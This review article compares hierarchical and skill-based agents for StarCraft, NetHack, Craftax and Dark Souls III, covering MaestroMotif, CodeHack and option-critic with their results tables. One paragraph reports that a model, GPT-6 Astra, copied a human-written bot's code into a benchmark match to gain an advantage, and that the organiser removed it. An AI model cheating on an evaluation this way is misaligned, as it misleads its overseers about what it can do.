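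With GPT-4o as the planner and no examples, PLAP outperformed four of five standard bots. With Qwen2-72B as the planner, two example plans and some expert tips, it scored higher than CoacAI, a hand-written bot that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. Cui and colleagues made the examples on the same eight-by-eight map they mainly used for testing, so the result may not carry over to other maps. The game also advanced only after the model had answered, so slow answers didn't hurt the model as they would in real-time play.

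### Bots that language models write

A language model can also avoid the delay by writing the whole agent in advance. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models one hour each to program a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. The first round, in September 2026, had 50 model-written bots, nine competitive bots by human programmers and three demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead among the models.

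*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the October round, in which models began with a skeleton bot that could only mine. They also received a combat simulator, a map analyser and the code of the demonstration bots, and could play practice games and read the logs. The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against strong bots. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots.

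McPheeters does not describe how the finished bots are organised, so it is unclear whether the models divided the work into modules as Lee and colleagues did. The bots are C++ programs that play without calling the language model, and each one played 234 games in the October tournament after one hour of programming.

Code is also easy to copy. Lane (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra had taken a human-made bot to gain an advantage in StarSkirmish. The model downloaded Stardust, a leading bot from 2020, and entered its code in a match, according to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model continue. The October benchmark gave models no internet access, so its results don't have this problem.

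Language models did much worse when they had to play Brood War live. *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow) reports 171 matches between models, none of which played above beginner level. Older models often lost their bases while they were still thinking. Yet the fastest player did not win most often. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at a high reasoning setting, taking 12.6 actions a minute, and 14 of 18 at a low setting, taking 25.7. Its opponents were other language models, most of them about as slow, so long thinking hurt it less than it would have against a programmed bot.

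## MaestroMotif: learned skills under a controller written as code

When Lee and colleagues trained two networks of their StarCraft II agent at the same time, it won far fewer matches than when they trained the networks in turn. This happened even though people had already decided what each network was for. Training everything together is harder for an agent that has to invent its own skills, because its controller can't learn when to call a skill until the skill does something useful, and the skill gets little useful practice until the controller calls it in the right places.

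Learning where a skill may start adds another difficulty. In their survey of the field, Klissarov and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a skill fails in some state, the agent learns not to start it there, and so the agent never practices it enough to succeed.

### Option-critic and the disappearing skill

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained everything together anyway. The designer chooses only the number of skills. The skills, their stopping rules and the controller all learn from the game's own reward, without subgoals or demonstrations. Within each skill, training makes primitive actions that lead to high rewards more likely. It adjusts the stopping rule according to the skill's *advantage*:

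A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with skill o, and V(s′) is the value of letting the controller choose again. Training makes the skill more likely to stop in that state if the advantage is negative and more likely to continue if it is positive.

In a grid of four rooms, option-critic learned skills that mostly ended near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as important. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than agents without skills. With eight skills, option-critic also beat DQN, an early end-to-end Atari agent, in three of four games.

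But if the controller always picks the best skill, V(s′) equals the highest Q(s′, o) among the available skills, so the advantage can never be positive. Training can then make stopping more likely but never less likely, and skills shrink towards single steps. Bacon and colleagues noticed this tendency themselves.

To remedy this, they added 0.01 to the advantage. Suppose the best skill is worth 1 and the current one 0.995. The advantage is −0.005, but adding 0.01 raises it to +0.005, so the current skill tends to continue. If the current skill is worth 0.98, the total is −0.01 and the skill still tends to stop. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar margin, the deliberation cost, as how much better a new skill must be to replace the current one.

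Someone has to choose the margin for each game. If it is too small, the skills still shrink, and if it is too large, the agent has little reason to switch skills. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues also reports agents in which a single skill takes over every episode, and it lists a general solution to both kinds of collapse as an open problem.

### Where the benefit of hierarchy comes from

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied four tasks that two-level agents could solve and ordinary agents could not. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, push blocks out of its way, or push them to a target. In the best two-level agent, the upper level set a new target position every ten steps, and the lower level moved the robot's joints to reach it.

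The upper level might help by making learning easier or by leading the robot to more useful experience. To separate these effects, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary single-level policy on data drawn 70% from its own attempts and 30% from the two-level agent's. When training added up three steps of actual reward before relying on the policy's own estimates of later reward, the policy performed about as well as the two-level agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. A single-level policy that summed rewards the same way but learned only from its own attempts made almost no progress.

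Two methods were then tested for producing good experience without an upper level. The first trained five ordinary policies on the task reward and switched among them at random, keeping each for several steps. The second alternated between a policy for earning the reward and one for walking to random positions. Each matched the two-level agents on three of the four tasks.

Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore came from exploration. A robot that keeps up one behaviour for several steps reaches places it would rarely reach if it switched behaviour at every step. However, each agent learned a single task, so the experiments don't show whether skills help with later tasks.

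### From a sentence to a reward

Reusing skills in new tasks is the main purpose of MaestroMotif, a NetHack agent. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, avoided much of the difficulty of joint learning by fixing the controller and the stopping rules before training the skills. They chose five skills and described each in a sentence or two:

| Skill | What the description asks for |
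|---|---|
| Discoverer | Explore the current level, fight and collect items, but don't take the stairs |
| Descender | Go down as quickly as possible |
| Ascender | Go up, whatever the consequences |
| Merchant | Sell to shopkeepers and negotiate with them, without stealing |
| Worshipper | Use altars to find out whether items are cursed or blessed |

The agent is built in five steps:

1. A person writes the descriptions.
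2. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reads pairs of game events and picks the one that better fits a description, or neither.
3. A network learns a reward for each skill from these choices.
4. A larger version of Llama, with 405 billion parameters, writes the code that starts, stops and sequences the skills.
5. Reinforcement learning trains each skill on its own reward.

Each event in step 2 consists of a message from the game, some of the hero's statistics, such as the dungeon level, and the changes in those statistics over the last 100 steps. The events come from an earlier agent's games and from recordings of human players.

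The reward network assigns a number r to every event. The difference between two numbers predicts which event the language model will prefer:

P(a preferred to b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

For example, suppose the Descender's network gives a score of 2 to reaching a new level and 1 to finding gold. This predicts a 73% chance that the language model will prefer the new level. Training widens the gap between the two scores if the language model prefers the new level and narrows it if the language model prefers the gold. After thousands of comparisons, the network can score events without calling the language model.

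To learn from partial progress, a skill needs a ranking of the states that lead up to success. Asking the language model for scores directly would be simpler, but according to the survey by Klissarov and colleagues, such scores can reliably detect success yet be too coarse to rank those states.

Klissarov and colleagues also made the rewards harder to exploit. Only about the top 15% of reward values count, or 5% for the Discoverer. Repeating an event lowers its reward, so a hero gains little by triggering the same message again and again. An event counted twice over the last 20 steps earns an eighth of its usual reward.

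### Training the skills inside fixed code

The code that decides when a skill can start checks the symbols around the hero. The Worshipper can start near an altar and the Merchant near a shopkeeper, and finding either one also interrupts whichever skill is running. The other three skills can start anywhere. During training, the controller explores a level with the Discoverer, goes down with the Descender and repeats this until it reaches a maximum depth. Then it works its way back up.

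The language model tests its own controller code by writing a small simulation and checking whether the resulting sequence of skills matches the instructions. If it doesn't, the model revises the code, up to three times.

The stopping rules are code, so training can't shrink the skills to single steps. No skill can take over the game by earning more reward than the others, because the controller is also code. The skills never receive the game score. One network, based on the contest entry CDGPT5, runs all five skills, with an extra input that indicates which skill is active.

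The skills still affect one another, since each one starts wherever the last one left the hero, and this helped during training. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most of them failed to learn. When the skills shared episodes, the simpler ones improved first and brought the hero to the shops and altars where the Merchant and the Worshipper could practise. This fits what Nachum and colleagues found, that hierarchy helps mainly by providing better experience.

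The network design also mattered. Performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer on top of a shared network. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the skills interfered with one another's training because the controller used them unevenly, calling the Discoverer almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper. In the robot tasks, Nachum and colleagues likewise found that separate outputs on a shared network did worse than separate networks.

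### A new controller for a new task

To give MaestroMotif a new task, a user describes it in words, and the language model writes a new controller without changing the skills. One test, Discovery Hunger, requires the hero to find the Gnomish Mines (a side branch of the dungeon), eat there after getting hungry, and then reach the Delphi, a level between 5 and 9 in the main dungeon.

The generated controller has two Boolean variables, which record whether the agent has explored the Mines and whether it has eaten. The controller sends the agent toward the Mines until the first is true, runs the Discoverer until the second is true, and then has the agent return to the main dungeon and descend. Generating a controller takes about 9,000 tokens on average, which at the time cost a few cents and took less than a minute. Competing methods that trained a separate policy for each task needed several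 days of GPU time per policy.

The printed code for Discovery Hunger mistakenly marks the food as eaten as soon as it calls the Discoverer to look for some. The language model also writes code that updates such variables from the game, and this code may correct the value in time. If it doesn't, the hero can leave the Mines without having eaten. A programmer can find the mistake by reading the code and fix it in a line or two.

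Another problem is harder to fix in the controller. The level above the Mines has two staircases down, but the controller can't tell the Descender which one to take. If the hero ends up in the main dungeon instead of the Mines, the controller can only call the Ascender and try again, and the Descender may take the same staircase again. A parameterised skill, like those in PLAP, could take the staircase as an argument.

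### Results in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with several alternatives. Motif, their earlier method, learns a single reward from a language model's preferences and trains one policy for the whole task. Another baseline trained on the task's actual reward plus the game score. A third had Llama choose every primitive action. These are the success rates:

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score | Llama alone |
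|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach the Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect gold, defeat 25 monsters, then quit | 24.8% | 0% | Not reported | 0% |
| Gain experience, sell an item, then survive | 7.1% | 0% | Not reported | 0% |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | Not reported | 0% |

MaestroMotif also averaged 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers and 1.6 items checked at altars, while no alternative averaged more than 0.08 on either measure. MaestroMotif's figures combine three training runs, with three generated controllers for each.

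Motif and Llama improved little or not at all when their prompts included all of MaestroMotif's descriptions and even its generated controller code. Motif still reached the Mines in 9% of games, and Llama in 0.3%. MaestroMotif's advantage therefore did not come simply from having more information in the prompts.

The tests are weaker evidence that the five skills would suit an unexpected task, because the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks. The Merchant and the Worshipper match the shop and altar tests exactly. The agents also had a command that made the hero eat or drink a random item from the pack, which made food easier to use. All of the goals belong to the early game. Llama's results are also little evidence of what newer language models can do, such as GPT-6 Astra, which won the whole game with a harness of its own.

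In further tests, performance fell to almost 30% of its full level when the language model behind the rewards compared messages without the hero's statistics. Leaving out only the recent changes in those statistics lowered it by a similar amount. Without those changes, "hungry" could mean either that the hero has just recovered from fainting or that the hero is running out of food. Larger language models wrote better controllers, but testing and revising the code helped only the largest one.

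### Readable controller, unreadable skills

MaestroMotif combines a symbolic controller with neural skills. If the hero dies on the way to the Delphi, a record of the controller's choices shows which skill was running, but not why it pressed the keys it did, because the skill's behaviour is stored in network weights. In CodeHack, by contrast, a programmer can read the skills line by line.

A skill's name can even be misleading. If the language model often preferred events in which a shopkeeper quoted a price, the Merchant skill might learn to collect offers and refuse every sale. The controller would still call it "Merchant", and its code would look correct. The skill's written description wouldn't reveal the error either, because the skill learned from the reward network rather than from the description. Someone would have to watch the skill play or count completed sales to catch the error.

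Correcting a skill takes more work than correcting the controller. A person has to change the skill's description, collect new comparisons, train a new reward and then retrain the skill. MaestroMotif's five skills are separate in the controller's code but share one network, so retraining the Merchant could also change how the Descender plays.

In return, nobody has to write the code for fighting or finding a staircase, and a trained skill can respond to situations its designer never listed.

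### Who decides what the skills are?

MaestroMotif learns skills automatically, but a person chooses which skills it learns. *Skill discovery* aims to automate that choice too. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues covers methods that find skills through play, in recorded data, or with large pretrained models.

Some methods look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that many routes pass through. The Ascender and the Descender owe something to this idea, since staircases connect the levels of NetHack. Other methods look for variety. One of them, DIAYN, trains a second network to guess which skill is running from the state the agent is in, and rewards the skill when the guess is good:

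reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability the second network gives to the correct skill z in state s, and p(z) is how often the agent uses that skill. With five equally common skills, the reward is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, when the network gives the correct skill a probability of 80%, and 0 when it gives 20%, which is no better than chance. But five skills that each move the hero to a different spot in the same room could all receive high rewards without helping the hero win. The survey notes that skills found by such methods often cover only a small area.

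No single measure of a good skill works for every purpose. Skills that speed up one task can slow down another, and methods pursue such different aims that they are hard to compare. Finding the best skills can be intractable even when the aim is precise. For example, choosing a limited number of skills to minimise planning time is NP-hard, even in small games without randomness, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

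Pretrained models reduce this search by using what people have written about a game. They can suggest goals, judge events or write skills as code. According to the survey, this assumes the model already has some knowledge of the environment. NetHack suits the approach because its players have been writing guides for decades, but a language model would have much less information to use in a game that nobody has described.

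## CodeHack: the same agent with skills, without them and with both

In CodeHack, a language model chooses among skills that programmers wrote, whereas in MaestroMotif, code chooses among trained skills. Cupiał and colleagues built CodeHack to measure how much skills contribute to an agent's play. They tested the same models with the same view of NetHack and changed only the available actions, which were skills, primitive actions or both.

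### One runtime, three menus

The library has 78 Python skills for NetHack, in five families:

| Family | Skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and navigation | 16 | Explore the level, go to a room, take the stairs down |
| Combat | 9 | Fight hand to hand, throw or shoot, go to a choke point |
| Doors and special places | 11 | Open a door, push a boulder, leave a shop |
| Items and equipment | 23 | Pick up a weapon, put on a helmet |
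| Food, recovery and clean-up | 19 | Eat a corpse, pray, drop cursed items |

LuckyMera's hero would have needed the skill "go to a choke point" against the crowd of rats. A few entries, such as "yes", "no" and "cancel", only respond to prompts from the game.

Between the model and the game sits a runtime, the software that carries out the skills and keeps records. Suppose the model selects "go to a room":

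1. The skill's code looks up a route on the stored map of the level and issues one step.
2. The runtime reads the new screen and updates its records of the map, the monsters and the hero's pack.
3. It stops the skill if the hero has lost health, or if a hostile monster has appeared that can reach the hero.
4. Otherwise the code issues the next step, and so on until the hero arrives or the code finds no way to continue. The model then chooses again.

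LuckyMera tests a skill's preconditions before running it. CodeHack lets the model select any skill at any time, and a skill that doesn't apply returns without taking a step. The runtime reports the lack of progress, but the model has already used a call.

The same runtime handles primitive actions, treating them as skills that last one step. Whichever actions are on the menu, the model receives a text description, a map drawn in characters, the inventory, a summary of what the runtime has stored about the level and a short history of recent turns. An agent without skills therefore has the same memory as an agent with them. This isolates the effect of skills better than most comparisons do, because an agent with a skill library usually also has better records of the game, and it is easy to credit the skills with improvements that came from the records.

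Since many commands in NetHack take several keys, a model using primitive actions needs three calls just to throw a javelin to the east.

### Results without training

Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 language models, from a three-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5, without training any of them on the game. Each model played 64 games per menu, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of the expense. The hero was a human Valkyrie, and each game lasted at most 5,000 steps.

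The main measure, progression, comes from BALROG. It uses the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the hero reached. Records of human games give, for each of the two, the probability that a player who got that far went on to win. Progression is the larger probability, with the starting point counted as 0% and a win as 100%. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Measure | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
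|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Model cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |
| Tokens per game | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |

Every model made more progress with skills than with primitive actions. GPT-5 got furthest. With skills, it reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of its games and the Gnomish Mines in 47%, compared with 3% for each with primitive actions.

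Skills reduced the average cost by 86%, because a game needed only about a fifth as many calls to the model. Most of this average comes from GPT-5, which cost $50.41 per game with primitive actions and $6.44 with skills. The average for the other 13 models fell from about $0.80 to $0.14. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B, used more tokens with skills than without. Both made almost no progress with primitive actions, so those games were probably short.

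A cheap model with skills could beat an expensive one without them. Llama 3.3 70B with skills averaged 2.24% progression at about $0.10 per game, while GPT-5 with primitive actions averaged 1.78% and cost about 500 times as much.

Cupiał and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on seven MiniHack tasks, 32 times per task with skills and 32 times without. Skills raised the success rate on every task, by 55 percentage points on average. GPT-5 with skills almost always succeeded on the three tasks that require only finding a staircase among rooms and corridors. Success rose from 28% to 97% on the wand task, in which the hero has to find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur that guards the stairs. The hardest task combines a large maze, a river of lava and a minotaur. GPT-5 completed it a quarter of the time with skills and never with primitive actions.

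The MiniHack tests added seven skills for crossing lava and levitating, such as "cross lava river", and all three quest tasks contain a lava river. These gains therefore partly reflect how well the programmers fitted the skills to the levels. The full game is a better test of a general skill library because nobody can prepare a skill for everything the hero will meet.

### Why a menu with both costs more

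Agents that could use both skills and primitive actions made 95% as much progress as agents with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. Each primitive action takes a whole model call and advances the game by at most one key press. The prompt also has to describe both sets of actions, which makes every call longer. The model also has to choose between skills and direct control, which it doesn't always do well. Cupiał and colleagues saw GPT-5 switch to primitive actions too late or use them aimlessly.

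The wider menu seems to have hurt mainly the six of the 14 models that answered without reasoning first. Their average progression fell from 1.18% with skills alone to 0.87% with both. The eight models that reasoned before acting averaged about 2.6% with either menu. But the six were all Llama and Gemma 3 models, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

### When the library has no suitable skill

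Despite the extra cost, having primitive actions as well as skills lets the agent continue when the skills fail. In one of GPT-5's games, a guard in a vault demanded that the hero drop all gold. AutoAscend has a strategy for this situation, but CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold. GPT-5 opened and cancelled unrelated menus, called "explore" without effect, and walked north and back. Eventually it used two primitive actions to drop all 650 gold pieces and two more to follow the exit corridor east, then returned to "explore".

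In another game, the ranged-combat skill reported that the hero had no ranged weapon, although the pack contained a javelin. GPT-5 threw the javelin with three primitive actions and killed a gas spore, a monster that explodes when it dies. GPT-5 then walked to the weapons on the floor and called a skill to pick them up.

Cupiał and colleagues chose these two episodes as illustrations and do not report how often such recoveries succeed. They tested the skills more systematically by removing one family at a time and having Gemma 4 31B play 64 games with each reduced library. Removing the exploration family hurt performance most, because it includes the skills for taking stairs, and without them an agent with only skills had little means of getting deeper into the dungeon.

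Agents that also had primitive actions generally lost less when skills were removed. Losing the exploration skills still hurt them most, followed by the skills for doors and special places, and then the combat skills. They could still walk to a staircase, but only one step at a time.

Most real gaps in a skill library are smaller than a whole missing family of skills. Adding primitive actions to the full set of 78 skills did not improve average progression, so the remaining gaps seldom mattered in these games. They would probably matter more in the later parts of NetHack, which require rarer actions and which no agent reached.

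### Training the controller

A language model can also learn to use the menu better. Cupiał and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward was the change in the game score, and the skills themselves stayed fixed. These are the averages for the two models before training and after 264 updates:

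| Measure | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.13 → 1.50 | 1.65 → 4.89 | 2.47 → 5.18 |
| Progression | 0.2% → 1.7% | 0.9% → 3.5% | 1.5% → 3.9% |
| Game score | 29 → 269 | 85 → 545 | 197 → 612 |

The gain in depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with primitive actions, and 8.6 times as large with both. The advantage was largest for depth. The gain in progression was only about 1.5 times as large with skills and 1.7 times as large with both, and the results for game score were similar. The agents with primitive actions probably learned to gain experience near the top of the dungeon, which raises progression and score without taking the hero deeper.

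The same number of updates also gave the agents different amounts of play. Every update used 16 decisions from each running game. If a skill lasts ten steps on average, an agent with skills plays 160 steps of each game per update, while an agent with primitive actions plays at most 16. Some of the faster learning may therefore come from more experience.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on which resource is limited. In NetHack, a game step takes very little compute compared with a call to a language model, and agents with skills also improved faster per hour of training. Where the game is slow or expensive to run, comparing agents after the same number of game steps would be more useful.

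With the wider menu, training raised the share of Llama's calls that went to skills from 41% to 78% in the median game, partly because the model produced fewer invalid answers. Over all games together, however, about a third of calls went to primitive actions both before and after training, possibly because of a few long games with many single steps. Llama came to rely on a few skills, those for exploring, descending, fighting hand to hand, opening doors and searching for hidden doors. A much smaller library might have worked almost as well in this part of the game.

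Cupiał and colleagues also tried imitation before reinforcement learning. Gemma 4 31B played 1,024 games with skills, and the two smaller models learned to copy its choices. This is the progression of each model under the different kinds of training, always with skills only:

| Model | No training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
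| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.59% | 3.49% | 3.45% | 4.46% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.49% | 3.41% | 4.36% | 5.25% |

After imitation alone, Llama and Qwen both did about as well as their teacher, which averaged 3.21% in the main test. The networks that Piterbarg and colleagues trained to copy AutoAscend never came close to its performance. Those networks had to reproduce a strong player's individual key presses, whereas Llama and Qwen only had to reproduce how a much weaker player chose among skills that already worked.

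With both kinds of training, Qwen, which has only four billion parameters, made slightly more progress than GPT-5 did with skills and no training (4.64%). This result also required the teacher's games and the extra training.

Some of what Llama learned in NetHack carried over to the seven MiniHack tasks. Its average success rate rose from 56.5% to 61.8% with skills and from 12.2% to 24.8% with primitive actions. By this measure, the agent with primitive actions gained more from training, though it started far lower. Llama with skills became worse at the wand task.

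### How much does the language model contribute?

If an agent's performance comes almost entirely from its skills, simple rules could replace the language model. Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Playing NetHack with LLMs*. They compared NetPlay, an agent in which GPT-4 chooses among hand-written skills, with a priority list of seven rules, such as fighting nearby monsters, healing when health falls below 60% and exploring if there is nothing else to do.

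GPT-4 averaged 285 points over 20 games as a Valkyrie, and the priority list averaged 250 over 100 games. Scores varied so much from game to game that the difference isn't meaningful. When Jeurissen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a guide with some of AutoAscend's strategies, its average rose to 405 points, far below AutoAscend's own average of 11,342 with the same role.

GPT-4's advantage was that it could follow new instructions, which the priority list had no way to accept. In one small test, the agent had to hit a statue with a wand. It often stood on top of the statue and zapped itself, and it succeeded once in five attempts. When told to stand beside the statue and aim towards it, the agent succeeded every time.

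With the same 78 skills, average progression in CodeHack ranged from 0.23% for Gemma 3 4B to 4.64% for GPT-5, so it matters which skills the model chooses. Cupiał and colleagues did not test a fixed rule as the controller. A carefully written priority list might have beaten most of the models, and it would have needed no model calls.

### Costs and baselines outside the comparison

The $0.59 per game covers only the language model. People who knew NetHack well wrote the skills, then corrected them after automated tests and trial games played by humans and by GPT-5. If this work cost $20,000 (an invented figure), the library would pay for itself after about 455 games with GPT-5, which saves about $44 per game with skills. The other 13 models save about 66 cents per game on average and would need about 30,000 games. The library is free to download, so other NetHack teams avoid this expense,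 but a team working on a different game has to write new skills.

The baseline with primitive actions also makes more model calls than it needs to, because it uses a separate call for every action. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets its agents send up to 30 primitive actions at once, which saves calls without a skill library. Unlike a skill, a batch can't adjust to what happens partway through, so it is a simpler but less reliable way to save calls. Comparing skills with batches would show how much of the 86% comes from making fewer calls and how much from good code.

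The models' age also limits the conclusions. GPT-5 was the strongest model in Cupiał and colleagues' comparison, and average progression stayed near 2% even with skills. The 5,000-step limit also kept every agent far from a win, since GPT-6 Astra needed 37,140 turns to win the game Kenny reported.

Fox and colleagues measured progression in the same way, but allowed 20,000 actions per game and used newer models, which could also write and run their own Python code. One agent, running GPT-5.6, kept a log of everything it had seen and done, and searched it with code. Its best first game reached 25.7%. Its best game in each five-game series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for an agent without the log. All five games in a series used the same seed, so the agent could also use the log to look up what it had already found in that dungeon.

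For comparison, the best of 37 games by GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox, a harness that provides ready-made pathfinding and exploration, reached 12.6%. These figures can't be compared directly with CodeHack's averages because they describe the best games, and Fox and colleagues found that first games were usually weak. The models and time limits also differed. But the figures do show that an agent built on primitive actions can get much further than the 1.78% that GPT-5 averaged with those actions. The nearly threefold advantage of skills therefore applies to models up to GPT-5 that choose one action at a time, and it could be larger or smaller for a model that writes its own code during the game.

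## An action role-playing game and Craftax: how much training the end-to-end policy gets

The language models in the CodeHack study knew something about NetHack before their first game, whether or not they had skills to call. A network that learns from scratch starts by pressing keys at random, so its results depend heavily on how long it trains. In *Learning Transferable Skills in Action RPGs via Directed Skill Graphs*, Najar (2026) trained a modular agent and an end-to-end policy for about 250,000 steps each, and the end-to-end policy never won. In Craftax, a dungeon game built for research, a single network earned 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion training steps.

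### Five skills that play at the same time

Dark Souls III is an action role-playing game in which a knight fights large monsters in real time. Najar's agent fights the first boss, Iudex Gundyr. It has to keep the boss in view, stay close enough to hit it, dodge its blows, and decide when to attack or drink from a healing flask. A separate small network handles each job:

| Skill | What it observes | What it can do | What it earns reward for |
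|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction of the boss, direction of the camera, angle between them | Turn the camera four ways, or wait | A small angle |
| Lock-on | The same angle, and whether the view is locked onto the boss | Switch the lock on or off, or wait | Keeping the lock |
| Movement | Positions of the hero and the boss | Walk in eight directions, or wait | Staying close to the boss |
| Dodge | The boss's current animation, which way both fighters face, distance, the hero's health and stamina | Dodge, or wait | Surviving without damage or exhaustion |
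| Heal–attack | All of the above for Dodge, plus the hero's animation, the boss's health and the flasks left | Attack, drink, or wait | Dealing damage, avoiding it, and winning |

The agent reads these values from the computer's memory instead of the screen. For each animation, it reads a number that identifies the move in progress and how much of the move has played, so the dodge network can learn to roll at a particular moment in a particular swing.

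In most of the agents described so far, a controller picks one skill at a time. Najar's agent has no controller and runs all five networks at once, each with its own keys, while a fixed rule merges their latest outputs into one command. These skills make each decision in a fight smaller but, unlike options, don't reduce the number of decisions. The networks have 5, 2, 9, 2 and 3 choices, so together they can produce 540 combinations, but each network has at most nine choices to compare.

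### Training along the chain

In a *directed skill graph*, an arrow from one skill to another means that the first must be trained before the second. Najar's graph is a single chain from camera through lock-on, movement and dodge to heal–attack.

Najar trained the camera network, froze it, trained the lock-on network with the frozen camera network running, and trained the remaining networks in sequence the same way. Each new network therefore trains in the situations that the finished ones create. When the dodge network starts training, the three earlier networks already bring the hero face to face with the boss, where dodging matters. The heal–attack network comes last because a hero who can't dodge reliably may commit to attacks and take many hits.

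Lee and colleagues also froze parts of their StarCraft II agent during training, but later retrained them. For the first part of the fight, Najar trained each skill only once, so later skills had to work around the faults of earlier ones. The dodge skill never became fully reliable, which gave the heal–attack network an incentive to play aggressively and finish the fight before the damage added up.

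The first three skills came close to their maximum return quickly. Dodging was the hardest to learn because a badly timed dodge gets the hero hit, so early random attempts can be misleading. After training, the hero survived about twice as long as with random dodging. Healing was also difficult because the hero had only one flask per fight, so the network had few examples of drinking to learn from. All five skills together took about 230,000 steps.

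### Retraining two skills for a changed fight

Partway through the fight, the boss changes its attacks. Najar treated the two parts as separate tasks. The agent wins Phase 1 by removing 415 of the boss's 1,037 health points, which takes 9 to 14 ordinary hits, and Phase 2 by removing about 500. To see how much the last two skills contributed in Phase 1, Najar replaced them with random choices:

| Dodge | Heal–attack | Wins in Phase 1 |
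|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 44% |
| Random | Trained | 16% |
| Trained | Random | 4% |
| Random | Random | 0% |

Each figure comes from 25 fights, so an agent that won 44% of them could have a true win rate between about 27% and 63%.

In Phase 2 the boss has more health and hits harder, but is less aggressive at close range. The hero also gets a second flask. Without retraining, the agent won 33.3% of fights that started at medium distance and 12.5% of those that started far away. Najar then retrained only the dodge and heal–attack skills, leaving the other three frozen, and the win rate from medium distance rose to 52%.

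Such *selective retraining* suits this fight because a camera that follows the boss works equally well against any attack, but a dodge timed for one swing may fail against another. Freezing a skill also prevents forgetting. When a single network trains on a new task, the updates can overwrite what it learned on the old one.

The rise from 33% to 52% could be chance, since each condition had about 25 fights. Najar gives no results after retraining for fights that start far away, where the agent had the most to gain. Najar also doesn't compare selective retraining with retraining all five skills, so we can't tell how much practice the selective approach saved.

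Both phases also take place in the same arena against the same boss. The dodge network recognises attacks by their ID numbers, and a different boss's attacks would have numbers that weren't in its training. Najar also tested the phases separately, so the results don't include a win rate for the whole fight, in which the hero would start Phase 2 with the damage taken in Phase 1.

### The network that dodged backwards

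The end-to-end baseline is a single DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). It receives all 25 numbers that the five skills use between them and picks one of 16 actions. Najar planned to train it for 500,000 steps but stopped at about 250,000 because its return had stopped improving and each further step took real time. The network had settled into repeatedly locking onto the boss and dodging backwards. This did not delay the hero's early deaths, and the network won none of its 25 test fights.

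The comparison was fair in some respects. Both agents used DQN and read the same state, and the single network had slightly more practice than the five skills combined. The gap between 11 wins and none is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agents differed in more than whether they were divided into skills.

The largest difference was the reward. The single network trained only on the heal–attack reward:

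r = 5Δh − 15Δb − 5D + 5W

Δh and Δb are the changes in the hero's and the boss's health, as fractions of their maximum. D is 1 if the hero dies, and W is 1 if the boss is defeated. A hit that removes 40 of the boss's 1,037 points adds about 0.58 to the reward, and a blow that removes a fifth of the hero's health subtracts 1. To land its first hit, the network has to find the boss, approach it and strike at a safe moment, but only the strike is rewarded. Early in training, the network will often lose health when it approaches the boss, so retreating can seem the better choice.

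The camera, lock-on and movement skills had rewards for these missing steps. Najar withheld them from the single network to avoid confusing it with a mixture of signals. This worry is reasonable, since a network could collect points for standing close to the boss and looking at it. But withholding the rewards means that the experiment tests the effect of the extra rewards as much as the effect of separate networks. Training a single network on a weighted sum of all five rewards would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

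The single network also had fewer ways to act than the five skills. It could issue only one of its 16 commands per step, so unlike the skills, it could not walk diagonally or turn the camera while attacking.

Using DQN may have favoured the modular agent. Najar chose it as a simple, conservative test and notes that it is sensitive to how an agent explores. A dodge network that chooses between two actions in episodes of at most 512 steps has much less to explore than a network with 16 actions and episodes of up to 2,048 steps. Najar left most settings at their defaults and ran a single copy of the game.

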